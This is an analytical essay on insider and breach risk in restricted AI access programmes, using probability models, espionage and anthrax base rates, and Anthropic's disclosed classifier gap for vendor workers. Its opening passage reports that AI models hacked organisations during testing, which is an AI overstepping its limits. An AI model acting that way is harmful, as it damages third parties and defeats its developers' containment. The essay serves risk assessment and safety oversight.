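The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed serious failures, but they were failures to contain models during testing. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked another company, days before Anthropic disclosed its first three cases. We can learn little from these failures about whether OpenAI's or Google's approved users have shared accounts, or whether their vendors' workers have had access to unguarded models.

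A developer that has published no such failure may have had none, found one and kept it private, or never looked. Anthropic's history shows how easily a company can miss such a problem. When it published a long report on its risks in February, its classifiers had been off for tens of thousands of workers for about nine months, so the absence of incidents in that report was not proof of safety.

Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. A simple check would be to list every platform through which people reach a developer's models, including those that vendors use, and send a harmless test request through each to see whether the classifiers respond. Publishing the result would be informative even if the developer found nothing wrong, provided it said which platforms it had tested.

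For now, counting published incidents would make Anthropic look like the least safe developer, though it may only be the most open. Its list is also incomplete, because it withheld one incident entirely from the August report. A Claude model that reviewed a draft with access to internal documents judged that incident to be among the most informative about model alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

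thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described, and was surprised mainly that it chose to reveal them. That favourable judgement depends on the published failures being a large share of the serious ones. If Anthropic selected them from a much longer list, the same report would be a reason for more concern.

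## How does the risk grow as more users and organisations are admitted?

Published incidents are too few, and developers disclose them too unevenly, to show how risk changes as a programme grows. The general pattern can still be estimated from probability theory. In a small programme, doubling the number of users roughly doubles the chance that at least one of them is a threat actor, a person who intends serious harm. In a large programme, it may already be almost certain that at least one user is a threat actor, so further growth mainly increases the number of threat actors.

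### The chance of at least one threat actor

Call p the chance that an approved user is a threat actor in a given year. The chance that the user is not one is 1 − p. If users are independent, so that one person's intentions are no guide to another's, the chance that none of n users is a threat actor is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number, the average over many such years, is np.

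Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000. This value is purely illustrative, as are all the inputs below except those from a named source.

| Users | Expected number of threat actors in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

One of the two larger groups is the size of the exemption allowance that Anthropic gave a life sciences company. The other is the size of a vendor workforce that, according to The Next Web, had access to models without biological classifiers. The percentages are not estimates for those groups, whose true p is unknown.

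For the small groups, the two measures are nearly equal (0.02 and 2%). They diverge as np approaches one, because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the expected number keeps rising. With 10,000 users, the expected number is one threat actor a year, but about 37% of years would have none, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more.

By this formula, vetting would have to keep p below about 1 in 3,900 with 200 users, and 1 in 195,000 with 10,000, to hold the yearly chance of a threat actor under 5%. In February, Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time, and wrote that its vetting would have to keep improving to stop these from adding too much risk. On this model, if the number of users grows fivefold, p must fall to a fifth to keep the expected number of threat actors constant.

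The right p also depends on the harm. People willing to steal money with an AI system are surely far more common than people willing to start an epidemic with one, so a single programme has a different p for each.

### Adding the organisations

Each organisation also adds the risk of a break-in. Let q_j be the yearly chance that an outsider compromises organisation j and reaches the restricted system, and let n_j be its number of approved users. A breach that exposes only the payroll does not count. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one threat actor or one compromise is

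1 − ∏ (1 − q_j)(1 − p)^(n_j)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the organisations are multiplied together.

With 50 organisations of 20 users each and a q of 1%, the chance that all 50 organisations avoid compromise is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The chance that none of the 1,000 users is a threat actor is 90.5%. Multiplying the two gives a 54.7% chance of neither a breach nor a threat actor, and so a 45% chance of at least one. Breaches alone would give 39.5% and threat actors alone 9.5%, so most of the risk comes from breaches.

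Staff become the larger source of risk once an organisation has more than about q/p users, which is 100 with these inputs.

| Organisations × users at each | Expected compromises | Expected threat actors | Chance of at least one of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 50 × 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 50 × 500 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 1 × 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 64% |
| 650 × 15 | 6.5 | 1 | more than 99.9% |

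The last two rows have almost the same number of users, but one resembles Anthropic's life sciences customer and the other a programme as large as Google's Fairwind. A developer should look hardest at the people in a case like Anthropic's, and at the partners' networks in a case like Fairwind.

Spreading the same number of users across fewer, larger partners probably does mean fewer breaches, though not by as much as the formula implies. Putting the same 1,000 users into 10 organisations rather than 50 would cut the total from 45% to 18%. But that calculation keeps q at 1% whatever the organisation's size, even though every extra login gives an outsider another account to steal. A breach of a large partner can also expose more accounts.

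### Several years

The risk accumulates over years as well as across users. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to how long a civilisation can last once many people are able to destroy it. If E people have that power and each has a yearly chance P of using it, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). For a given P, the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Similarly, 200 users over five years carry as much risk as 1,000 users in one year, about 9.5% if P is 1 in 10,000.

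The number of years until the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% is roughly 0.7 divided by the expected number of failures a year. With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 35 years for 200 users, eight months for 10,000 and seven weeks for 50,000. For the programme of 50 organisations with 20 users each, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 45% over one year to 84% over three and 95% over five.

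Growth shortens these times further. Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of people with the power to end civilisation grows by only 1% a year. AI programmes grow much faster. For example, Project Glasswing roughly quadrupled its partners in two months. A programme that starts with 50 organisations and adds 50 every year accumulates 500 organisation-years in its first four years, compared with 200 if it stayed at 50. If q is 1%, this raises the expected number of compromises from two to five.

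Multiplying by years is correct only if each year brings a fresh risk, as it does with breaches and with honest employees who may later turn hostile. Infiltrators are already hostile when approved, so keeping the same 10,000 people for five years adds no new ones. If p described infiltrators alone, the chance would stay at 63%, apart from the effect of staff turnover, instead of rising to 99%. Most known insiders turned hostile after they joined, so the better default is probably to assume that risk accumulates over time for people as well as for networks.

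### When failures share a cause

Real users and organisations are not independent. Dozens of partners may use the same login service, so a single flaw exposes all of them. Harmful intentions also cluster in time. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) notes that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and news coverage of one kind of attack may inspire others to copy it. A developer's mistake can also be a shared cause of risk, as in Anthropic's classifier gap.

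If 50 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39.5%, and the chance that all 50 are is practically zero. At the other extreme, the only way in is through a login service they all use, which has a 1% chance of failing that year. The chance of any compromise is then only 1%, but a failure compromises all 50. The expected number of compromised organisations is 0.5 in both cases.

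Uncertainty about p has the same effect, because any error in the estimate applies to every user at once. Suppose a developer with 10,000 users thinks p is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000. If p is zero, there is no risk. If p is 2 in 10,000, the chance of at least one threat actor is 86%. The overall chance is therefore half of 86%, or 43%.

| In a year, with 10,000 users | p certainly 1 in 10,000 | p either 0 or 2 in 10,000 |
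|---|---|---|
| Expected threat actors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 43% |
| Chance of at least three | 8% | 16% |
| Chance of at least five | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The average number of threat actors is the same in both columns, but in the second they fall in fewer years, with more in each. A developer that cared only about avoiding any failure would prefer the second column, while one that could handle a single bad user but not five at once would prefer the first.

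Sotos writes that any spread around the average P makes survival less likely. This is true when people differ, but not when the uncertainty is shared. If one of the 10,000 users is certain to be a threat actor and the rest certainly are not, the average is again 1 in 10,000, yet the chance of at least one is 100%. The same average can therefore give a chance of 43%, 63% or 100%, so estimating it does not determine how likely a first failure is.

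Experience can reduce shared uncertainty. In the example with two possible values of p, a year without any threat actors makes it much more plausible that p is zero, and the chance of at least one threat actor in the second year falls from 43% to about 10%. If p were known to be 1 in 10,000, that chance would still be 63% after a first year without any.

This argument needs care because a developer knows only that it noticed no threat actors, and it may have missed some. If it had a one-half probability of noticing each one, the second-year chance falls only to 23%. If it could not notice any of them, a year without detections is no evidence that there were none. Anthropic was close to being unable to notice threat actors among its vendors' workers during the classifier gap.

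### From a threat actor to actual harm

A threat actor with an approved account has not yet hurt anyone. To estimate harm, we have to multiply by the chance that the person attempts serious misuse (a), the chance that the attempt succeeds (s) and the chance that nobody detects and stops it in time (u). The expected number of harmful events in a year is

n × p × a × s × u

With a at 30%, s at 10% and u at 50%, only 1.5% of threat actors cause the harm they intend. A programme with 10,000 users then has a 63% chance of containing at least one threat actor, but only a 1.5% chance of a harmful event. With 50,000 users, those chances rise to 99% and about 7%, so a programme can be almost certain to contain a threat actor and still be fairly unlikely to suffer a harmful event. The reductions depend entirely on a, s and u, which are even harder to measure than p.

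Each factor must be the probability of that step going as the threat actor wants, given that the earlier steps did. Righetti makes this adjustment for people who succeed at difficult laboratory work. Because they are likely to be unusually capable or determined, Righetti estimates their chance of also overcoming the practical obstacles outside the laboratory at more than the roughly 20% that comparisons suggest for novices in general.

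Ignoring the link between threat actors' ability to succeed and their ability to escape detection can seriously understate the risk. Suppose half of a programme's threat actors are experts, with a 20% chance of success and a 90% chance of escaping detection. The other half are amateurs, who never succeed and have a 10% chance of escaping detection. Multiplying the average chance of success (10%) by the average chance of escaping detection (50%) gives a 5% chance of succeeding undetected. The true figure is 9%, because only the experts can succeed and they usually escape detection.

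The number of steps in an attack affects which users pose the most risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a chain of steps from intent to attack to ask whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. Suppose a weak actor has a 50% chance of completing each step, a strong one has a 90% chance, and weak actors are 50 times as common. Over eight steps, a strong actor is about 110 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so the few strong actors pose more risk in total. If AI reduces the chain to three hard steps, a strong actor is only about six times as likely to succeed, and the weak majority poses most of the risk. A more helpful model could therefore change which users its developer should worry about.

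Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson, argues that counting people is the wrong approach. Montague thinks so few research efforts could produce a biological agent capable of mass harm that policies to control large numbers of people do more damage than good. Montague would instead have intelligence agencies look for the large, recognisable programmes that such work requires. In the formula above, this means that s is almost zero for nearly everyone, so n hardly matters. The objection is serious for models that add little to a user's abilities. It is weaker for restricted models, which developers hold back because they may raise s, and weakest for exempt life scientists, some of whom already have the training and laboratories.

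### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti's report is the most fully worked public example of this kind of calculation. It estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money;
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
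- the share of those who could also overcome real-world obstacles;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares the present with a scenario in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning. In that scenario, an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree could do the laboratory work.

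| Righetti's central estimates, without and with AI coaching | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of people who could carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of those added come from groups in which Righetti thinks the intention to attack is rarer.

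However, greater ability may also increase intent, because more people may think an attack worth trying if a model makes success more likely. Righetti estimates the effect of raising both for science and technology graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of intent to 1 in a million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year, because the two factors multiply.

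Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI coaching is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 12.75%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave a median estimate of 0.6%, close to Righetti's own. They had read a draft of the reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached similar numbers independently.

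The model describes the whole world before any safeguards, but its inputs also allow a rough estimate of what restriction achieves. If 10,000 exempt users all resembled Righetti's laboratory biologists with AI coaching, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,000, roughly a sixty-fifth of the worldwide figure. This assumes 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a 40% chance of laboratory success, a 67% chance of overcoming the other obstacles and a 20% chance that a release spreads. About half of these users' risk would exist without AI, since Righetti gives such biologists a 20% chance of laboratory success unaided.

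The group is a tiny fraction of the 220 million people in the model but accounts for a much larger share of the risk, because biologists are more able to do the work and, in Righetti's judgement, more likely to try. The rate of intent, 0.3 in a million, is more than 300 times lower than the illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, because it covers one very rare ambition rather than every kind of serious misuse. Righetti's range for this rate runs from ten times lower to ten times higher. The calculation leaves out stolen accounts and breached partners, so the estimate covers only insiders.

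### When to count harms and when to fear the first

How bad one event can be determines whether a developer should look at the expected number of harmful events or the chance of the first. Much cybercrime consists of separate, limited harms. A company that loses money to a fraud or has to rebuild its systems suffers badly, but a second attack adds about as much harm as the first, so the expected count is the right measure. If a successful misuse costs $2 million on average, the inputs above give an expected loss of $30,000 a year for 10,000 users, or $3 per user. The benefits of access could easily exceed that.

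The chance of at least one threat actor can be a misleading measure of how this kind of risk grows. Going from 50,000 users to 100,000 raises that chance only from 99.3% to nearly 100%, but it doubles the expected number of threat actors from five to ten and also doubles the expected loss. The small rise in the chance of at least one threat actor is therefore no reason to admit more people.

When the risk is a pandemic, the first event could kill millions, so a developer cannot wait for it before improving its safeguards. With Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the 10,000 exempt biologists would account for about 400 expected deaths a year, half of them because of AI. But almost every year would have no deaths, and a very rare one would have an enormous number, so the developer could learn little about whether the programme was safe from a long run of years without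 deaths.

A programme with this kind of risk is tolerable only if the probability of a catastrophe is far below 1. In that range, the probability is very nearly equal to the expected number of catastrophes, so doubling the number of similar users roughly doubles the probability of a catastrophe.

Cyber harms range from limited to catastrophic. An attack that shut down power or hospital systems across a country would be closer to the pandemic case than to ordinary fraud. A developer therefore needs both measures for the same model, and may reasonably accept a few expected frauds but not a much smaller chance of a national blackout.

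### Users who mean well

Well-meaning users can also cause harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants to act only if the result would be good overall, but has to rely on an estimate, which is the action's true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each member has some chance p of making an error large enough to make it look beneficial. The chance that at least one of N members acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for threat actors.

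Everyone in the model is unselfish and unbiased, but the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. An approved user like this might publish a dangerous flaw to force a slow supplier to fix it, or lend a login to a gifted colleague whom the programme had turned down. A background check would not predict either act, because the person has nothing to hide.

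Misjudgement may be much more common than malice. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action does net harm equal to one standard deviation of people's errors in estimating its value. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about one half. If the harm is three times as large, only 1 person in 740 would misjudge it, but the chance that somebody acts is still 6.5% with 50 users and 24% with 200, and it is almost certain with 10,000. Colleagues who discuss their work will often share the same errors, which lowers these figures, but every new dangerous discovery gives users another chance to misjudge.

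Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can discuss the decision first, though this is difficult when the information is itself dangerous to share. They can demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In another of the paper's examples, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. Setting the threshold this way requires knowing roughly how many others could act, which a Glasswing or Fairwind user can only guess. They can also defer to an existing rule or a majority vote. This is probably the most practical course for a vetted programme, since the developer can write a rule on publication into the terms of access.

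Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member can veto an action, because each added member makes a mistaken veto more likely. If 50 partners had to approve an urgent security warning and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would block it.

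Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is overstated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw that affects all agents however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues' own results support the point, since people who adjust their thresholds for acting avoid much of the loss. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending people who act alone, and observes that others often bring up the curse to stop somebody from acting.

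Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support people who act against the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that in more deferential times the unilateralist's curse may have offset too much caution. For restricted AI systems, the case for acting alone is strongest when a user wants to expose misconduct by the developer or an employer, and a programme can protect such disclosures by giving users a confidential route to a regulator. The case is much weaker when the user wants to publish a dangerous method, because nobody can withdraw the method if the user turns out to be wrong.

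## How often do screened people turn out to be malicious?

The calculations above used an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for p. No developer has published a measured rate of malicious users, so the nearest evidence comes from other people screened before getting access to something dangerous, such as holders of US security clearances and scientists who handle lethal pathogens. To turn a count of bad cases into a rate, we also need to know how many people could have become cases, over how many years, and what the compilers counted as a case.

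### Spies among clearance holders

The best records are American. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, describes 209 people known from public sources. The 209 include people who only attempted espionage, who defected or died before trial, or who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, provided the evidence was clear. They also include people who leaked secrets to the press or broke export control laws.

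Of these people, 138 held a clearance when they began. The number of clearance holders is less certain. In its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to secrets, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The total was 4,917,751 in 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, but that was only the third official count. The rates below all assume 4 million clearance holders.

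| Period in which the spying began | Known spies with a clearance | New ones per year | Rate per clearance holder per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 1.5 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 5.0 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 1.4 | 1 in 2.8 million |

At the most recent rate, 10,000 users would produce about one new spy every 280 years. The rate in the 1980s was more than three times as high, partly because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, often without success. One decade's rate may therefore not predict the next decade's well, even for the same crime in the same country.

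The value of the access also seems to matter. Of the 37 cleared people who began spying after 1990, 26 held Top Secret clearances, compared with only a third of all clearance holders in 2019. If that proportion was typical of the whole period, people with Top Secret clearances became known spies about five times as often as those with lower clearances, despite passing a stricter check. They had more to sell, and counterintelligence officers probably watched them more closely. A rate for ordinary clearance holders may therefore understate the risk from people with the most sought-after AI access.

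Contractors appear no more likely to offend than government staff. Their share of known offenders roughly doubled to 21% after 1990, but they also made up 24% of clearance holders in 2019. Herbig attributes the rise in their share of offenders to the government's hiring of more contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

All these rates are too low because they leave out spies whom nobody has caught or publicly identified. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuba in 1983, as a graduate student, and later held several US government jobs. The public learned of her spying only in 2013. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. A spy who began in 2010 and went uncaught for as long as they did would not be counted until 2040.

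Long spying careers also mean that there are more active spies at any given time than new ones each year. If 1 in 2.8 million clearance holders started spying each year and continued for ten years on average, about 1 in 280,000 would be spying at any given time.

Counting only cleared spies also leaves out people who used somebody else's access. Of the 209 people Herbig studied, 62 held no clearance when they began spying, and 21 of those 62 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information. Gwendolyn Myers never had such access, but she transcribed the notes and documents her husband brought home. An employee of a partner organisation could similarly give a relative the model's answers without sharing a login.

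### Pathogens and nuclear material

A 2002 law bars US laboratories from giving anyone access to the most dangerous pathogens without government approval, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, listed 8,902 active risk assessments of individuals in its annual report for 2024 and said it had denied access to 18 people.

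The 18 refusals are 0.2% of the 8,902 assessments, but this is not a rate of malice, because the 18 did not get access and an old criminal conviction can be enough for a refusal. The refusals also all happened in one year, while the assessments may date from several. The figures do provide a useful denominator of about 9,000 people whom the government trusts with agents that could kill many others.

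Research on nuclear insiders has the opposite gap, with cases but no total number of screened workers to compare them with. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft at nuclear sites whose circumstances are known, and that they also commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites. The nuclear record is a strong reason to guard against insiders, but it does not show how rare malicious insiders are. If outsiders never succeeded alone, the insider share of nuclear thefts would be 100% whether one worker in a thousand stole or one in ten million.

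The nuclear cases also show why one rate cannot cover every motive. One saboteur set off explosives on a reactor's steel pressure vessel. Bunn and Sagan think this attack, like many others, was meant as a message to management rather than an attempt to spread radioactivity. The saboteur belongs in a count of malicious insiders but probably not in a count of people who want to kill thousands.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

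The closest precedent for a biological attack by a trusted scientist is the anthrax letters case. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attack and later received a $5.8 million settlement from the government. Investigators eventually came to suspect Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at USAMRIID, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins developed anthrax vaccines, held a security clearance and had helped the FBI analyse the spores. He died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and held Ivins solely responsible, but no court tested the evidence.

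Much of that evidence was scientific. The FBI used genetic mutations in the spores to trace them to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed this work and concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source, but thought the FBI had overstated their strength. Someone would also have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents before posting them. The committee did not judge the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

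A separate panel, mostly psychiatrists, read Ivins's medical records and found signs of danger going back decades, including obsessive stalking, break-ins and talk of poisoning someone. The panel thought this history should have disqualified Ivins from holding a clearance, but the people responsible for the clearance never followed up the information. The panel already knew that the FBI blamed Ivins. Many people with troubling psychiatric records never hurt anyone, so the signs would have been less decisive in 2000 than they seemed afterwards.

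It is not certain that Ivins sent the letters, but if another approved scientist did, the number of malicious insiders used to estimate p is still one. It falls to zero only if the attacker was an outsider.

A rate based on one case is very rough. If about 9,000 Americans worked with such pathogens each year, they accumulated 216,000 person-years (one person with access for one year) from 2001 to 2024, for a rate of 1 in 216,000. But starting the count in the year of the attack guarantees that it includes a case. Starting in 1975 would lower the rate to 1 in 450,000, though fewer people probably did this work before 2001. Chance adds much more uncertainty. A single attacker would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 18 million a year.

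Even that range may not apply to people who want to start a pandemic. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, and the first letters told their recipients to take penicillin. Prosecutors thought Ivins wanted to rescue a struggling vaccine programme by frightening the country. If they were right, he accepted that some people might die but was not trying to kill as many as possible.

### Grimes's model of leaks

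Several researchers have tried to estimate how reliably large groups keep secrets. The best-known attempt is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes set out to show that most grand conspiracies would soon have come to light. In Grimes's model, each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in a year. The chance that N people have exposed it after t years is

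1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For PRISM, Grimes assumed that 30,000 people knew and that the secret had a 50% chance of lasting the six years it did. This gives a p of about 1 in 244,000 a year. The same method gives a similar rate for Tuskegee but 1 in 4,000 for the FBI laboratory, where only about 500 people knew. At the lowest of these rates, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years.

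Critics have objected that all three secrets were ones that leaked. Leaving out secrets that were kept makes leaks look more common than they are. Using 30,000 as the number of people who knew about PRISM causes an error in the other direction, because that was roughly the agency's whole staff and far fewer can have known. The formula is also faulty. If the conspirators gradually die, the calculated chance that the secret has ever come out can fall over time, which is impossible.

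Each estimate is also unreliable because it depends on a single event. If 30,000 people really knew about PRISM, its exposure after six years would be compatible with any rate from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 50,000.

Grimes's leakers are also poor proxies for threat actors. Edward Snowden disclosed PRISM and Peter Buxtun disclosed the Tuskegee study because they thought the public ought to know. A restricted AI programme could have the same rate of leaks even if nobody in it wanted to build a weapon. The model is more useful for estimating how often an approved user would reveal a developer's secrets for reasons of conscience.

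### What 50,000 AI contractors can tell us

The only large dataset on AI users covers roughly 50,000 vendor workers whose platforms ran without biological classifiers. If Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse because none of them was a threat actor, we can calculate an upper bound on p, the probability that a screened person is malicious.

If p is the probability that a screened person is a threat actor, the chance that none of n people is one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often treat a value of p as implausible if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% gives a p of almost exactly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 50,000 people, the upper bound is 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 17,000. A true rate of one in many millions would also fit the result.

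The calculation assumes the review would have caught every threat actor. If the transcript search and the staff who checked its results together had a 50% chance of recognising real misuse, the ceiling would double. If one of the few ambiguous conversations came from a real threat actor, the ceiling would rise to about 9.5 in 100,000, even with perfect detection.

Many workers may also not have known that the classifiers were off. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would reasonably have assumed that a company like Anthropic was watching, and may never have asked. Someone who asked once and was refused might have concluded that the safeguards worked and not tried again. The transcripts would contain little or no evidence of such people, even though they had the intention and the access.

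If k is the share of threat actors who would have tried, and d is the chance that the review would recognise an attempt, the ceiling becomes 3/(n × k × d). The first row below follows from the rule of three alone, and the others use invented values to show how quickly the ceiling rises.

| Share who would have tried (k) | Chance of recognising an attempt (d) | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 in 100,000 |
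| 100% | 50% | 12 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 24 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 120 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 600 in 100,000 |

If 1 in 10,000 users were threat actors (an invented rate), the chance of finding none among the 50,000 would be less than 1% with perfect detection, so the review would be good evidence against a rate that high. If only one threat actor in ten would have both tried and been noticed, the chance of finding none would be 61%, and the review would be very weak evidence.

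The bound also covers the whole eleven months, not a full year of work. Contractors come and go, and if each stayed for three months on average, the 50,000 people would amount to only 12,500 person-years, which alone would raise the bound to 24 in 100,000 per year.

The Next Web reports that many vendors had weak screening, so the contractors may have been a riskier group than the employees whom Anthropic exempts after a manual review, which would make it more encouraging that no misuse was found in one year. But thezvi thinks that very few people want to carry out such attacks, and that probably nobody will until well after AI has made them possible. If so, finding no misuse was likely even if the missing classifiers had created a serious danger.

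A few contractors on the same platforms broke the rules in a less alarming way, by using an API key to run models outside their assigned work. If "a few" means three to five, the rate is 6 to 10 in 100,000. That is at least as high as the upper limit the rule of three gives for attempted biological misuse, and the true rate is probably higher because some of this rule-breaking will have gone unnoticed.

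### People who come because the access exists

Almost none of the contractors can have taken the job to use a model without biological classifiers, because even Anthropic did not know that they could use one. A publicly announced programme, however, could attract people seeking that access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes groups that have already used ordinary Claude models for harmful purposes, and people like them have an obvious reason to want a less guarded one.

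Clearance records include people who were recruited as spies before they got jobs with access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, then directed him to look for such a job. He got one at the State Department and eventually held a Top Secret clearance. Herbig found that 40% of those who began spying after 1990 were recruits rather than volunteers, although many recruits already had their jobs when they were approached.

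An active enemy can make the rate much higher. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, list attacks by Afghan troops on their foreign allies among the case studies in their research on insiders. In 2012, the worst year, there were roughly 45 such attacks from about 340,000 vetted Afghan troops, or about 1 in 7,500. That is several hundred times the rate of known spying among American clearance holders. NATO blamed most of the attacks on personal grievances rather than infiltration. The figure shows that a screened population can have a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, but it is not an estimate for AI users, because these were armed men in a war.

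People who seek out access also change the mathematics. The number of them depends on how attractive the model is and may have little to do with how many honest users a programme admits. If m threat actors apply and a share v of them pass vetting, the expected number in a programme is

np + mv

where p now covers only people who joined for ordinary reasons. Suppose that three threat actors apply and one gets through. In a programme with 200 users, that person is 1 in 200. With 10,000 users, the same person is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying a base rate from a large programme by the size of a small one would miss nearly all of this risk. Programmes that choose their partners, like Glasswing, are less exposed to direct applications, but a threat actor can still apply for a job at a partner or vendor.

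### Which values of p can be defended

The ranges below are for people who did not join in order to misuse their access. For spying, the lower end is the known rate since 1990. The upper end is the known rate from the 1980s multiplied by ten, based on a guess that nine spies went undetected for every known one. For mass harm, the lower end comes from Righetti's estimate of intent among laboratory biologists, and the upper end comes from the anthrax case.

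| Kind of harm | Closest evidence | Range for p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spying for a foreign state | US clearance holders | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 80,000 |
| Leaking secrets for reasons of conscience | Grimes's three cases | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 4,000 |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Anthropic's contractors | at least about 1 in 17,000, with no known upper limit |
| Serious cybercrime | no comparable group | none can be given |
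| Mass harm with a pathogen | the anthrax letters and Righetti's estimate | 1 in 30 million to 1 in 40,000 |

The gap for cybercrime matters most because most restricted programmes exist to control that risk. Spies are a poor comparison because they need a foreign buyer, while someone with a powerful hacking tool can steal money directly. A developer planning a cybersecurity programme can assume a rate of 1 in 10,000, but should also check whether its plans would still be acceptable at 1 in 1,000.

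For biology, the range is too wide to settle how many people should have exemptions. With 10,000 exempt users, the yearly chance that at least one would attempt mass harm ranges from 0.03% to 22%.

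## How much does vetting lower the risk?

Vetting can lower p, the share of users who intend serious harm, before anyone gets access. How far it lowers p depends mainly on the share of threat actors the checks catch, which no developer has published. We can still calculate how good the checks would need to be and compare that with how screening has performed elsewhere.

### What current programmes check

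Before Anthropic exempts a customer from the blocking classifiers, staff manually check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information (Anthropic, *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025).

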